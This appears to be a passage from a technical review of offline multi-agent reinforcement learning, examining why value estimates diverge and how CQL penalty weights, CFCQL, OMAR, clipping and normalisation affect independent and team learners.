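Here $G(X,X)$ contains the influence of each recorded pair on every other, and $G(X^*,X)$ contains their influence on the next-step actions used in the targets. If $A$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, some pattern of errors grows with each update. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue of $A$ the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. In the one-weight example, $A$ is $0.99 \times 2 - 1 = 0.98$, which gives the growth factor of 1.098.

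Yue and colleagues tested SEEM on D4RL, a standard collection of single-agent offline datasets, by training with different discount factors. Every run with a positive SEEM eventually produced value estimates above a million, and the estimates rose when SEEM did. For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that the reciprocal of the value estimate falls linearly to zero at a specific step. They fitted a line to the reciprocal over steps 450 to 500 of one run and predicted that the estimate would diverge at step 605, which it did.

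The theory has limits that matter for this baseline. It assumes that the highest-valued actions and the relative influences between inputs have stabilized, which Yue and colleagues observed but could not fully explain. It also leaves out slowly moving target networks. Yue and colleagues used feed-forward networks that took a continuous action as input, whereas the discrete baseline is recurrent and has one output per action. Self-excitation can occur in either design, but the growth laws may not hold for the baseline.

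For continuous actions, Yue and colleagues trace the excessive influence to extrapolation. A network with ReLU units becomes roughly linear far from its data, so a trend at the edge of the data continues outwards. In a small two-dimensional test, updating the output at a point near the origin changed the output at a distant point about 4.5 times as much. They propose layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard mean and spread before the ReLU. With it, influence was greatest at the updated point and faded with distance.

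On one D4RL walking task, layer normalisation kept both SEEM and the value estimates low, while weight decay and dropout made little difference. With only 1% of the transitions from nine locomotion datasets, normalisation raised the total score of single-agent CQL from 50 to 300 and that of TD3+BC from 70 to 228. With all the data, it changed the scores little. Without it, every method tested, including conservative ones, diverged on the smallest datasets, so the value estimates still need monitoring when training uses a CQL penalty.

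Bounded values can still rank actions badly. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) tests a critic that learned only from recorded next actions. In medium-quality data from the hopping robot, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62, where 1 is the largest possible. The actions with the highest estimated value averaged 0.95 without layer normalisation and 0.94 with it, so the estimates favoured actions near the edge of the allowed range in both cases. The proposed fix multiplies the rewards by a constant, which, combined with layer normalisation, makes the network distinguish more sharply between familiar and unfamiliar actions. It also trains the critic to give very low values to actions far outside the allowed range, so that the estimates slope downwards beyond the data.

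### Whether independence helps

With five agents and five actions each, an independent learner takes the maximum over five values, and a fully joint learner takes it over 3,125. If all the true values are equal and every estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum is too high by about 1.2 on average for the independent learner and about 3.6 for the joint learner. That difference is modest for 625 times as many candidates, and coverage matters more. In the earlier counting example, most joint actions had no records, but each agent's own actions had plenty, so the data would correct most errors in the independent learner's values.

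Amato describes a 2021 analysis that supports this reasoning. It found that errors spread faster from unseen to seen inputs when there are more possible actions for the same amount of data, which puts a joint learner at a disadvantage.

An agent's own actions can still be missing from the dataset, particularly when they are continuous. Jiang and Lu compared independent DDPG agents, which had no constraint on their actions, with independent agents using BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed for single agents. Each agent controlled part of a simulated robot. BCQ trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions, draws several candidates from it, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

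| Robot | Independent DDPG, no constraint | Independent BCQ | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −3.1 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Walker | 1.7 | 28.8 | 10.0 |
| Hopper | 9.0 | 18.0 | 10.7 |
| Ant | −48.4 | 51.5 | 19.3 |

The unconstrained agents scored below the behaviour policy on all four robots. Both learners faced the same recorded teammates, so transition bias cannot explain why one did so much worse than the other. Jiang and Lu attribute the failure to extrapolation error. Their table reports scores rather than the DDPG agents' value estimates, so it doesn't show whether the values diverged or just ranked the actions badly.

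Methods with a team value can fail on much simpler tasks. *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy task with three states and five agents. Each agent can stay, move up or move down, so there are only 243 joint actions. The dataset held 1,000 samples, all with rewards above 80% of the maximum. Unmodified QMIX's value estimates grew exponentially, and it learned a poor policy. Selecting only high-reward samples probably made the problem worse, because the network had no low-reward examples from which to learn which joint actions are bad.

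Kim and Sycara (2026), in *B3C*, varied the number of agents in a pursuit task, using three, six or nine predators. Their learner combined behaviour cloning with FACMAC, an actor-critic method that mixes individual critics' values into a team value. After adjusting for the datasets' different returns, they found that the learner's target values diverged faster with more agents.

An older comparison also favoured independent learners but is harder to interpret. *Energy-based Surprise Minimization for Multi-Agent Value Factorization* (2020) trained agents online and found that learning errors rose more in QMIX and VDN than in independent Q-learning. It attributes the difference to individual errors adding up. But a sum of several agents' values naturally has larger errors than one agent's value, so a fair comparison would first divide each error by the size of the values.

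### Divergence in a mixing network

*A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) compared three kinds of critic on expert data from two agents jointly controlling a simulated ant. Value estimates settled at bounded levels with individual critics and with a VDN sum. With a monotonic mixing network like QMIX's, the estimates grew exponentially and the critic's loss rose by several orders of magnitude for every random seed.

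This is the most direct evidence that leaving out the mixer can prevent divergence, but several other features also helped stabilise the individual critics. A regularisation term pulled the actors (the policy networks) towards the recorded actions. Every critic also had layer normalisation, a second estimate to limit overestimation and a slowly moving target network. The result therefore does not conflict with the collapse of Jiang and Lu's unconstrained agents. It also shows that layer normalisation in the individual critics was not enough to stabilise a mixer on top of them.

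Lee and colleagues explain the divergence through the mixer's Jacobian $J$, which measures how much the team value changes when the individual values change. If the mixer amplifies changes, an error in one agent's value becomes a larger error in the team value, which enters the next target. They argue that the updates become expansive when $\gamma \lVert J \rVert > 1$, where $\lVert J \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch an input.

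Taken literally, this condition is too strict. VDN adds the two agents' values, so its Jacobian is $(1,1)$ and $\lVert J \rVert = \sqrt{2}$. Multiplying this norm by a discount of 0.99 gives 1.4, yet VDN stayed bounded. A more plausible difference is that the mixer's weights are learned, so the team value can grow through both the individual values and the weights that multiply them. Growth in either increases the gradients for the other.

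The policy adds to the problem when the actor's loss has a form such as $-Q + \alpha \times \text{cloning error}$. If all values become 1,000 times larger while $\alpha$ stays fixed, the cloning term has little effect, and the policy can move away from the recorded actions. The critic must then evaluate actions even further from the data.

The fix has two parts. In the actor's loss, Lee and colleagues subtract the average team value from each team value and divide by the average absolute value, so that the overall scale no longer affects the balance with cloning. That slowed the growth without ending it. They then applied what they call scale-invariant value normalisation to the critic. For each batch, the learner computes the mean of the team values and their mean absolute deviation $\sigma$, holds both fixed, and normalises the prediction and the target with them. The mean cancels, leaving

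$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{\text{tot}} - y)^2\big].$$

The values that satisfy the original learning equation also satisfy this one. With both parts in place, the values stayed stable throughout training and the team performed about as well as the one in the expert data.

Dividing the loss by $\sigma^2$ shrinks the steps as the values spread out, but it cannot by itself reverse the feedback. If $\sigma$ equals $w$ in the one-weight example, the update becomes $w \leftarrow w + 0.098/w$. The weight still grows, but it reaches only about 4.6 after 100 updates instead of 11,500. The full stability that Lee and colleagues observed must therefore also depend on other parts of the system, perhaps on the actor staying close to the data. An independent learner has no mixer to stabilise, but the warning about a fixed cloning weight also applies to independent DDPG. The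 form of TD3+BC that divides the value term by its average size avoids this problem.

### What to log

Someone with a simulator can test the policy during training and notice when it collapses. In Kim and Sycara's plots, the test return fell as the target values began to diverge. Someone with only a dataset has to rely on the value estimates, and the following records are easy to keep.

- **The largest absolute value in each batch, for each agent.** If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, no true value can exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.99. The best return in the dataset usually gives a more sensitive alarm. An average over agents can hide one agent whose values have run away.
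- **The values of the recorded action and of the highest-valued action.** A widening gap means that the targets depend more and more on actions the dataset may not support. The share of highest-valued actions that are rare in the data helps to interpret it.
- **The average size of the policy's actions, if they are continuous.** Yue and colleagues saw the actions move to the edge of the allowed range when values diverged.
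- **The loss and the gradient norm.** In Lee and colleagues' runs with a mixer, the gradient norm grew exponentially before the divergence became explicit.
- **The predicted value at the start of recorded episodes, beside their actual discounted return.** A good policy should predict somewhat more than the behaviour policy earned, but not ten times more.

The shape of a diverging value curve depends on the optimiser. Yue and colleagues prove that with Adam, which rescales each gradient, a diverging network's weights grow linearly with time, and its values grow in proportion to time raised to the power of the number of layers. In their three-layer networks, ten times as many updates made the values about 1,000 times larger. This growth is a straight line on logarithmic axes and may look harmless early on. With plain gradient descent, the values can instead jump suddenly to infinity. Updating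 the target network by complete copies, as in the discrete baseline, can turn smooth growth into steps, one per copy.

Checking value estimates only at the final checkpoint can miss divergence that happened earlier in training. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of Q-learning on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game, and counted a run as "soft divergence" if any value exceeded the possible maximum of 100. Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, but no run reached infinite values. Many estimates rose above a million and later fell back below 100. These agents were learning online, where new experience could correct their estimates, but an offline learner's values may also rise and fall between two checkpoints.

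Computing SEEM requires gradients for many transitions, which takes a lot of compute for a recurrent network. A less demanding check based on the same idea is to take one small gradient step on a batch, then measure how much it changed the predictions and how much it would change the targets if they were computed with the current network. If the targets repeatedly move in the same direction as the predictions and by a larger amount, the feedback is present, even though the target network may keep it from showing yet.

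### How the remedies differ

An action constraint removes unfamiliar actions from the target and the final policy. For discrete actions, the learner can train a cloned policy and take the maximum only over actions that have a reasonable probability under that policy. For continuous actions, methods either choose among candidate actions generated as in BCQ or add a cloning term to the actor's loss.

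A cloning term works only if its weight is neither too low nor too high. Yue and colleagues varied the weight in Diffusion-QL, a single-agent method, on a task in which a four-legged robot has to cross a maze. With a weight of 0.5, the policy scored well at first, but then the value estimates diverged and its score fell to zero. With a weight of 10, the policy stayed so close to the poor recorded behaviour that it never got through the maze. Adding layer normalisation made the weight of 0.5 work.

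Another approach builds the target from recorded actions only. The simplest version, SARSA, uses the action that the agent actually took next:

$$y_i = r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(h_i', a_i').$$

A SARSA target uses the recorded next action, which removes the maximum that starts the feedback, but the critic then learns how good the behaviour policy is rather than how good a better policy could be. Implicit Q-learning gives more weight to the better outcomes in the data. ICQ, the method behind the 2021 analysis that Amato describes, averages over recorded actions after reweighting them by their estimated values. All three methods still need a constraint on the final choice of action. The hopping-robot critic that preferred actions at the edge of the range, for example, had learned from a SARSA target.

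Critic clipping keeps the learned policy's action in the target and limits the value it can contribute. Kim and Sycara combine it with behaviour cloning under the name B3C. In the notation used here, their target is

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(\bar{Q}(s',\pi(s')),\, R^*\big),$$

where $R^*$ is the highest episode return in the dataset, multiplied by a constant that they usually set to 1. An independent Q-learner can apply the same limit to its own maximum. In the one-weight example every return is 0, so the target becomes 0 and the weight shrinks by 10% per update.

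Clipping let Kim and Sycara rely less on cloning. On expert data for a six-agent HalfCheetah, FACMAC scored 1,043 with cloning alone and 5,404 with clipping added. The best recorded episode had scored 3,866, so capping the value estimates does not cap the policy's score at the same level. But on expert hopper data with a critic that did not use factorisation, clipping lowered the score from 3,598 to 1,549. All these tests used centralised critics, so they do not show whether clipping helps independent learners.

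The ceiling is loose late in an episode, when little reward remains, so clipping stops runaway growth but leaves smaller overestimates in place. Clipping can also lower correct values when rewards are negative. For example, if each step gives a reward of −1 and the shortest recorded episode lasts 100 steps, the best return is −100. The true value one step before the end is −1, but the clip would replace it with −100. A safer ceiling is the largest discounted return from any recorded step to the end of its episode. If the learner rescales its rewards, it has to compute the ceiling from the rescaled ones.

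| Remedy | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action constraint | Which actions the target and policy can use | Too weak and values diverge, too strong and the policy copies the data |
| Target from recorded actions | The next action in the target | The final policy may still choose an unseen action |
| Critic clipping | The largest next-step value | Overestimates below the ceiling remain |
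| Layer normalisation | How far an update affects unfamiliar inputs | Bounded values may still favour unseen actions |
| Scale-invariant value normalisation | The size of the critic's steps | The feedback may continue more slowly |

The remedies can be combined. For a discrete independent learner, layer normalisation and a correctly computed ceiling add little overhead, and the data and the penalty still determine which actions the learner chooses. But they do change the baseline, so researchers who use them should list them with the other settings and give competing methods the same protection.

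## Setting the strength of conservatism

The weight of the CQL penalty, $\alpha$, sets how conservative the learner is. If $\alpha$ is too low, value estimates can again grow out of control. If it is too high, the learner copies the actions in the dataset, including the bad ones. The right setting depends on how often good actions appear in the dataset and, for a team, on whether the penalty applies to each agent's own actions or to joint actions.

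### The effect on one agent's values

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed the penalty for a single agent. Applied to agent $i$ of a team, their loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{h_i}\Big[\sum_{a_i}\mu(a_i \mid h_i)\,Q_i(h_i,a_i)-\sum_{a_i}\beta_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,Q_i(h_i,a_i)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_i(h_i,a_i)-y_i)^2\big].$$

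Here $\beta_i$ is the behaviour policy, which gives how often agent $i$ took each action after history $h_i$ in the dataset, and $y_i$ is the usual target. The builder chooses $\mu$, the distribution over actions whose values the penalty lowers.

With a table of values, the loss splits into a separate problem for each action. The terms that contain one particular value $Q$ are $\alpha(\mu-\beta)Q+\tfrac12\beta(Q-y)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha(\mu-\beta)+\beta(Q-y)=0$, so

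$$Q = y-\alpha\Big(\frac{\mu}{\beta}-1\Big).$$

An action loses value if $\mu$ gives it more weight than the data does, even if the dataset contains it many times, and gains value if $\mu$ gives it less. *XAI-Guided Conservative Decentralized Execution for Offline Multi-Agent Network Slicing* (2026), which applies CQL independently to agents that divide up a communications network, describes actions in the dataset as free of penalty. According to the formula, that is true only of actions at least as common in the data as under $\mu$.

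This can hurt. Suppose an agent has five actions and $\mu$ is uniform, so each has a weight of 0.2. An action worth 10 that makes up 5% of the data has $\mu/\beta = 4$ and loses $3\alpha$. Another action, worth 8 and making up 50% of the data, has $\mu/\beta = 0.4$ and gains $0.6\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Value of the rare action | Value of the common action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 9.25 | 8.15 |
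| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 7 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 |

The worse action gets the higher value once $3.6\alpha$ exceeds 2, or when $\alpha$ is above about 0.56. This can happen even with plenty of data. With 10,000 records of this history, the rare action would appear 500 times, and the estimate of 10 could be very accurate. Collecting more data of the same kind would not change the penalty, because the formula uses only the action's share of the data, not the number of records.

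The log-sum-exp form makes the problem worse in this case. Kumar and colleagues derive it by setting $\mu$ proportional to $\exp Q$, which favours actions that currently have high values. If the other three actions have much lower values, the two leading actions each have a weight of about 0.5 when their values are equal. The rare action then loses $9\alpha$ and the common one loses nothing, so the ranking reverses at an $\alpha$ of about 0.22. Concentrating the penalty on the highest value suppresses a large overestimate efficiently, but it also suppresses a correct value that happens to be the highest.

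These thresholds are for a loss with a factor of one half on the squared error. The discrete baseline's loss, given earlier, has no such factor, so its CQL weight of 2 corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 1 here, which is above both thresholds.

The penalty also accumulates over time, because the next-step values in the target already include it. When Q-values are stored in a table, CQL gives the same values as ordinary learning with the reward changed from $r$ to $r-\alpha(\mu/\beta-1)$. A policy that always takes an action with 5% frequency in the dataset loses $3\alpha$ at every step, or $300\alpha$ in total with a discount of 0.99. $\alpha$ is therefore in the same units as the reward. If $\mu$ is uniform, multiplying all rewards by 10 requires multiplying $\alpha$ by 10 to keep the same balance.

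### Why a strong penalty leads to imitation

In the example, increasing $\alpha$ enlarges the shifts but leaves the targets at 10 and 8. Eventually the ranking depends only on the action frequencies, and the most common action has the highest value.

The log-sum-exp form makes the connection with imitation exact. For a recorded action $a$, the penalty is

$$\log\sum_b \exp Q(h,b)-Q(h,a) = -\log\frac{\exp Q(h,a)}{\sum_b \exp Q(h,b)}.$$

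The fraction is the probability of the recorded action under a policy that chooses actions in proportion to $\exp Q$. The right-hand side is therefore the standard loss for behaviour cloning with discrete actions, with Q-values in place of the cloning network's outputs. CQL minimises a Q-learning loss plus $\alpha$ times this cloning loss.

With a very large $\alpha$, a greedy Q-learner imitates the recorded agent somewhat differently from a cloned policy that samples its actions. If the recorded agent attacked 60% of the time and retreated 40% of the time, the clone does the same, but the Q-learner always attacks. Always attacking may work better or worse than the original behaviour, depending on the task.

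Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for policies in general. If $\mu$ is the learned policy $\pi$, CQL finds the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi,\hat M)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi,\beta)(s)\big],\qquad D(\pi,\beta)=\sum_a\pi(a)\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\Big)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a)-\beta(a))^2}{\beta(a)}.$$

$J(\pi,\hat M)$ is the policy's return in the task as estimated from the dataset. The divergence $D$ is zero only if the policy matches the behaviour policy. Because $D$ divides by $\beta$, it heavily penalises favouring actions that are rare in the dataset. This pulls the policy towards the data, which does little harm when the data come from experts but preserves the weaknesses of a weak team.

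### How the penalty grows with the team

A centralised learner can treat the whole team as one agent and apply CQL to joint actions. Shao and colleagues call this MACQL and compare it with their own method, CFCQL, which penalises changes by one agent at a time. Their formulas assume that the agents in the dataset chose their actions independently of one another. If $D_i$ is the divergence for agent $i$ alone, the two penalties are

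$$D_{\text{joint}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(D_i+1)-1,\qquad D_{\text{counterfactual}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i D_i,$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. Multiplying either by $\alpha$ gives the expected fall in the policy's value at one step.

Suppose each agent has five actions, the data is uniform over them, and each learned policy always picks the same action in a given state. Then $D_i = 1/0.2-1 = 4$.

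| Agents | Joint penalty | Counterfactual penalty | Independent learner's own penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 124 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3,124 | 4 | 4 |

The joint penalty grows exponentially with the number of agents because it is divided by the frequency of the joint action. If each of five agents independently takes its action with probability 0.2, that frequency is $0.2^5$, or 1 in 3,125. An independent learner's penalty is divided only by the frequency of its own action, so it does not depend on the number of teammates.

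A joint learner could compensate with a smaller $\alpha$, which is consistent with the theory because the minimum $\alpha$ in the guarantees shrinks as the divergence grows. But the divergence changes during training. With five agents, it is 0 while every agent follows the data, 4 when one agent has settled on a single action, and 3,124 when all five have. An $\alpha$ small enough for when all five have settled has almost no effect when only one has.

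### What an independent penalty misses

The independent penalty stays small because it does not account for how the agents' actions were combined. In the merged data from two equally active crews, each robot used each doorway half the time. If $\mu$ is uniform over the two doorways, $\mu/\beta-1$ is zero for both, so the penalty has no effect at any $\alpha$ and cannot discourage a mismatch.

If one crew supplied 60% of the runs, the penalty happens to help, because both robots then assign a higher value to the busier crew's doorway and choose it. This doesn't work in general. Suppose exactly one of three robots must go through the right-hand doorway, and they took turns doing so in the data. Each robot went left two-thirds of the time and always succeeded, so an independent penalty makes all three favour the left. Each robot closely imitates its own most common action, but the resulting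 joint action does not appear in the dataset.

Jin and Montana define a quantity, $\kappa$, that measures this kind of dependence. It is the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the recorded distribution of joint actions and the distribution that would arise if the agents chose independently with the same individual frequencies. For the two equal crews, it is

$$\tfrac12\big(|0.5-0.25|+|0-0.25|+|0-0.25|+|0.5-0.25|\big)=0.5.$$

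Their error bound adds up the individual agents' distances from the data, plus a term for $\kappa$ that does not grow with the number of agents. The bound is very loose, though. With a discount of 0.99, these terms are multiplied by 39,600, so a $\kappa$ of 0.5 adds 19,800 to the permitted error in a task where no value exceeds 100. The bound is more useful as a guide to how the error scales. Someone with a joint dataset can estimate $\kappa$ for frequently visited states before training, and a high value is a sign that independent penalties omit something important.

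### How CFCQL works

CFCQL learns a team value $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$. For each record and each agent, it keeps the teammates' recorded actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ and lowers the values of that agent's alternatives:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\sum_{b}\exp Q(s,b,\mathbf{a}_{-i})-Q(s,\mathbf{a})\Big].$$

The second term raises the value of the recorded joint action. In the doorway example, a record of (left, left) lowers the values of (right, left) and (left, right), the mismatches that an independent penalty misses. The learner's network determines whether it can use this information. For discrete actions, CFCQL uses QMIX, whose monotonic mixer cannot represent two equally good doorways. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits this limitation. For continuous actions, CFCQL uses a MADDPG critic, which does not have this restriction.

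The weights $\lambda_i$ can be equal, or they can be larger for agents that have moved further from the data. Unequal weights require an estimate of the behaviour policy. The practical formula in the appendix has a minus sign that would give agents with larger deviations smaller weights, contrary to the main text, so anyone implementing unequal weights should check the code. Shao and colleagues used equal weights on the particle tasks.

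With continuous actions, the policy update also changes one agent's action at a time. Each policy improves against the teammates' recorded actions, because the penalty has not lowered overestimates for combinations in which every agent's action has changed. On expert data for a simulated cheetah, replacing this update with MADDPG's usual one cut the score from 118.5 to 3.7. The learning target still uses all the agents' new actions together. Changing only one agent's action in the target as well raised the score on random data from 39.7 to 48.7 and made little difference on the other three datasets.

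### Performance bounds and the Equal Line experiment

Shao and colleagues bound how far each method can fall short of the best policy $\pi^*$. If every agent took every action with probability at least $\epsilon$ in every state of the data, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{joint}})\ge J(\pi^*)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon^n}-1\Big)-\text{sampling error},$$

$$J(\pi_{\text{counterfactual}})\ge J(\pi^*)-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon}-1\Big)-\text{sampling error}.$$

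With five agents, an $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a discount of 0.99 and an $\alpha$ of 1, the permitted shortfall is 312,400 for the joint penalty and 400 for the counterfactual one, not counting sampling error. If rewards lie between -1 and 1, the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200, so neither bound guarantees anything at that setting. To limit the shortfall to 10, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.025 with the counterfactual penalty and about 0.00003 with the joint one. The assumption about $\epsilon$ also excludes datasets in which an agent never tried some action, though these most need a penalty.

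In the Equal Line experiment, Shao and colleagues varied the number of agents. The agents start close together at one end of a line and earn a shared reward for spreading out evenly. Each has eleven moves of different sizes and directions. The dataset held 1,000 episodes from a fully trained QMIX team, and the researchers measured each method's performance relative to that team. As the number of agents rose, MACQL's relative performance fell sharply while CFCQL's stayed roughly stable.

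This matches the direction of the theory, but excessive conservatism should make the learner imitate the data, which should work well when the data come from an expert team. The collapse suggests that something else also went wrong. The same pattern appears in the StarCraft results, where MACQL won 1% of battles on expert data for 5m_vs_6m and plain behaviour cloning won 82%. One possible cause is that the implementation estimates the log-sum-exp from a sample of joint actions. Five agents with eleven moves have 161,051 joint actions, so any given update leaves most of them unpenalised. The experiment supports penalising one agent at a time over penalising the whole team, but it had no independent CQL learner, so it does not show how an independent baseline would have fared.

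### Independent CQL on the Spread task

An independent learner's penalty does not grow with the number of agents, but its performance can still get worse as agents are added. Pan, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Plan Better Amid Conservatism* using Spread, a task in which agents moving in one dimension must cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding or choosing the same one. They trained independent actor-critic agents with the CQL penalty on medium-replay data. With one agent, the learned policy clearly outperformed the behaviour policy, but this advantage shrank sharply as the number of agents rose to five.

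In a second version, each agent's reward depended only on its distance from its own landmark. The advantage over the behaviour policy then did not shrink as the number of agents grew. The number of agents therefore cannot be the cause by itself, and the agents' dependence on one another must matter.

Pan and colleagues attribute the failure to policies getting stuck at local optima in their critics' value estimates. A policy network improves by following the slope of the estimated value, so it can stop at an action that is better than its close neighbours but worse than a distant alternative. They plotted one agent's value estimates at one moment and found its policy stuck at such an action. In a cooperative task, one stuck agent can spoil the result for everyone. If each of five agents independently finds a good action 90% of the time, all five succeed together only 59% of the time. In the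 non-cooperative version, the average agent still succeeds 90% of the time.

Adjusting the policy's training did not solve the problem. As the learning rate increased from 0.0005 to 0.1, performance rose from 152 to a peak of 268 at 0.01, then fell to 100. Taking 5 policy updates per step instead of 1 gave 279, and taking 20 gave 264. A local optimum would produce these results, but so would a critic whose highest value is at the wrong action. The non-cooperative version can't separate the two explanations because it removes the need to coordinate and also makes the values much easier to learn, since teammates no longer influence each agent's reward.

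The best evidence for local optima is that searching the critic better improved the results, which would be unlikely if the critic were useless. Pan and colleagues also tried drawing candidate actions at random, which cannot get stuck in a local optimum. On a similar task with three agents, random candidates scored 24.3 with random data and 23.5 with medium-replay data, compared with 24.0 and 20.0 for independent CQL without any search. Their own search scored 34.4 and 37.9. Escaping a poor region is therefore only part of the benefit, and searching precisely seems to matter as well.

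The explanation does not apply to Q-learning with discrete actions. The agent compares the values of all its actions and always finds the highest, so it cannot get stuck in a local optimum. Pan and colleagues also found gains from their remedy on StarCraft tasks, but they trained policy networks that produced discrete actions through Gumbel-softmax. If a discrete independent Q-learner performs worse with more agents, the likelier causes are values that average over teammates' old behaviour and agents choosing actions that do not work well together.

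### How OMAR searches the critic

Pan and colleagues' remedy is offline multi-agent reinforcement learning with actor rectification (OMAR). It leaves the CQL critic's loss unchanged and adds a search over actions to each agent's policy update.

1. Train the critic on the agent's own records with the CQL loss.
2. Start a normal distribution over actions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.
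3. Draw 10 candidate actions and compute their values.
4. Move the mean towards the better candidates by weighting each in proportion to the exponential of its value, and recompute the spread. Draw candidates in this way for three rounds.
5. Choose the highest-valued action $\hat a_i$ among the candidates and the policy's own current action.
6. Train the policy to maximise

$$(1-\tau)\,Q_i(o_i,\pi_i(o_i))-\tau\,\big(\pi_i(o_i)-\hat a_i\big)^2.$$

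The first part of the objective is the usual policy update. The second pulls the policy towards $\hat a_i$, the action found by the search, even if a region of low values lies between them. TD3+BC has almost the same objective, but uses the recorded action instead of $\hat a_i$. OMAR took only 4.7% longer to run than independent CQL.

The standard deviation formula in the OMAR paper is worth checking before implementing it. As printed, it takes the square root of the sum of squared deviations without dividing by the number of candidates. With 10 candidates, the standard deviation would grow from 2 to about 6 and then 20, so the search would widen instead of narrowing.

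OMAR adds a setting that depends on the dataset, the weight $\tau$, which was 0.5 for random and medium-replay data, 0.7 for medium data and 0.9 for expert data. OMAR also makes $\alpha$ more important. A thorough search finds the critic's highest value even if it is an overestimate, so the penalty must already have lowered the overestimates. Pan and colleagues prove that OMAR can improve safely on the behaviour policy, but the result is for one agent in the task as its own data describes it, with teammates behaving as recorded, so it does not cover a team in which everyone changes at once.

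### Choosing $\alpha$

The theory shows how $\alpha$ should change with the amount of data but doesn't give a value to use. In Kumar and colleagues' guarantee, the $\alpha$ needed to keep the policy's estimated value below its true value is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records in the least-visited state, so four times as much data of the same kind would halve it. The formula also includes a constant that depends on how random the rewards and transitions are, which a builder rarely knows. Because the least-visited state sets the requirement, an $\alpha$ large enough for every state is larger than necessary in well-covered ones.

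The tabular formula gives a more practical starting point. A builder can train a cloned policy for each agent to estimate $\beta_i$, then decide how large an advantage a rare action should need in order to win. To preserve an advantage of $\Delta$, $\alpha$ must satisfy

$$\alpha<\frac{\Delta}{\mu/\beta_{\text{rare}}-\mu/\beta_{\text{common}}}.$$

In the earlier example, this threshold is $2/(4-0.4)$, or about 0.56. The real threshold will differ because a network shares information between histories, but the calculation shows whether a proposed $\alpha$ is roughly the right size. The comparison is valid only if the weight in the code is first converted to match the loss above.

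The next step is to try several values of $\alpha$. For each task, Pan and colleagues chose the best of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. A reasonable choice is the smallest $\alpha$ that keeps the value estimates stable in every run. On one of the particle tasks, Shao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ mattered more with expert and medium data than with random and medium-replay data. This may be because narrow data contains many actions with a very small $\beta$, whose values, according to the formula, change a lot when $\alpha$ changes.

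Kumar and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ automatically for continuous actions and fixed it for discrete ones. The automatic version raises $\alpha$ while the gap between the values of the penalised and recorded actions exceeds a target, and lowers it otherwise. The builder has to choose that target instead of $\alpha$.

More conservatism is not always safer. In 2020 experiments, adding a conservative penalty often brought large gains. With 1% of the records from an online run of the Atari game Q*bert, CQL scored 14,012, while a comparable learner without the penalty scored 384. But *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that, for a single agent that learns a model of its environment, penalty weights of 1 and 5 generally hurt performance, and a weight of 0.04 did about as well as no penalty. That penalty lowers rewards where the model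 is uncertain, so the numbers do not apply to CQL. The method also controls overestimation in other ways, but the results still show that a strong penalty needs justification.

Several measurements help to show which way $\alpha$ is wrong.

| Measurement | $\alpha$ probably too low | $\alpha$ probably too high |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted values | Above the best recorded return | Far below what the recorded team earned |
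| Chosen actions | Often almost absent from the data | Nearly always the most common action |
| Returns on datasets of different quality | Unstable, or collapsing during training | Close to each dataset's own average |

Some underestimation is normal. On three datasets from the hopping robot, Kumar and colleagues found that CQL predicted values 7 to 43 below the policy's actual discounted return. Without the term that raises the values of recorded actions, the predictions were 23 to 157 too low.

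The comparison in the last row of the table requires a simulator and at least one dataset from a mediocre team, because matching an expert team is already a good result. Kim and Sycara used this comparison to diagnose excessive behaviour cloning in a multi-agent version of TD3+BC. Its returns were only slightly above each dataset's average, while OMAR and CFCQL improved considerably on the poorer datasets.

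A weak penalty can also be mistaken for a network that is too small to fit the data. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests retraining single-agent CQL with a larger network if the penalty term stays close to 0. If the term remains near 0 after that, $\alpha$ is too low. This reading suits a penalty written as a difference between average values, where 0 means that the learner does not separate recorded actions from others. It would be wrong for a penalty that uses a log-sum-exp over all the actions. With five equally valued actions, that penalty is $\log 5$, or about 1.6, and it approaches 0 only when the recorded action's value is far above the rest, which is a sign of imitation.

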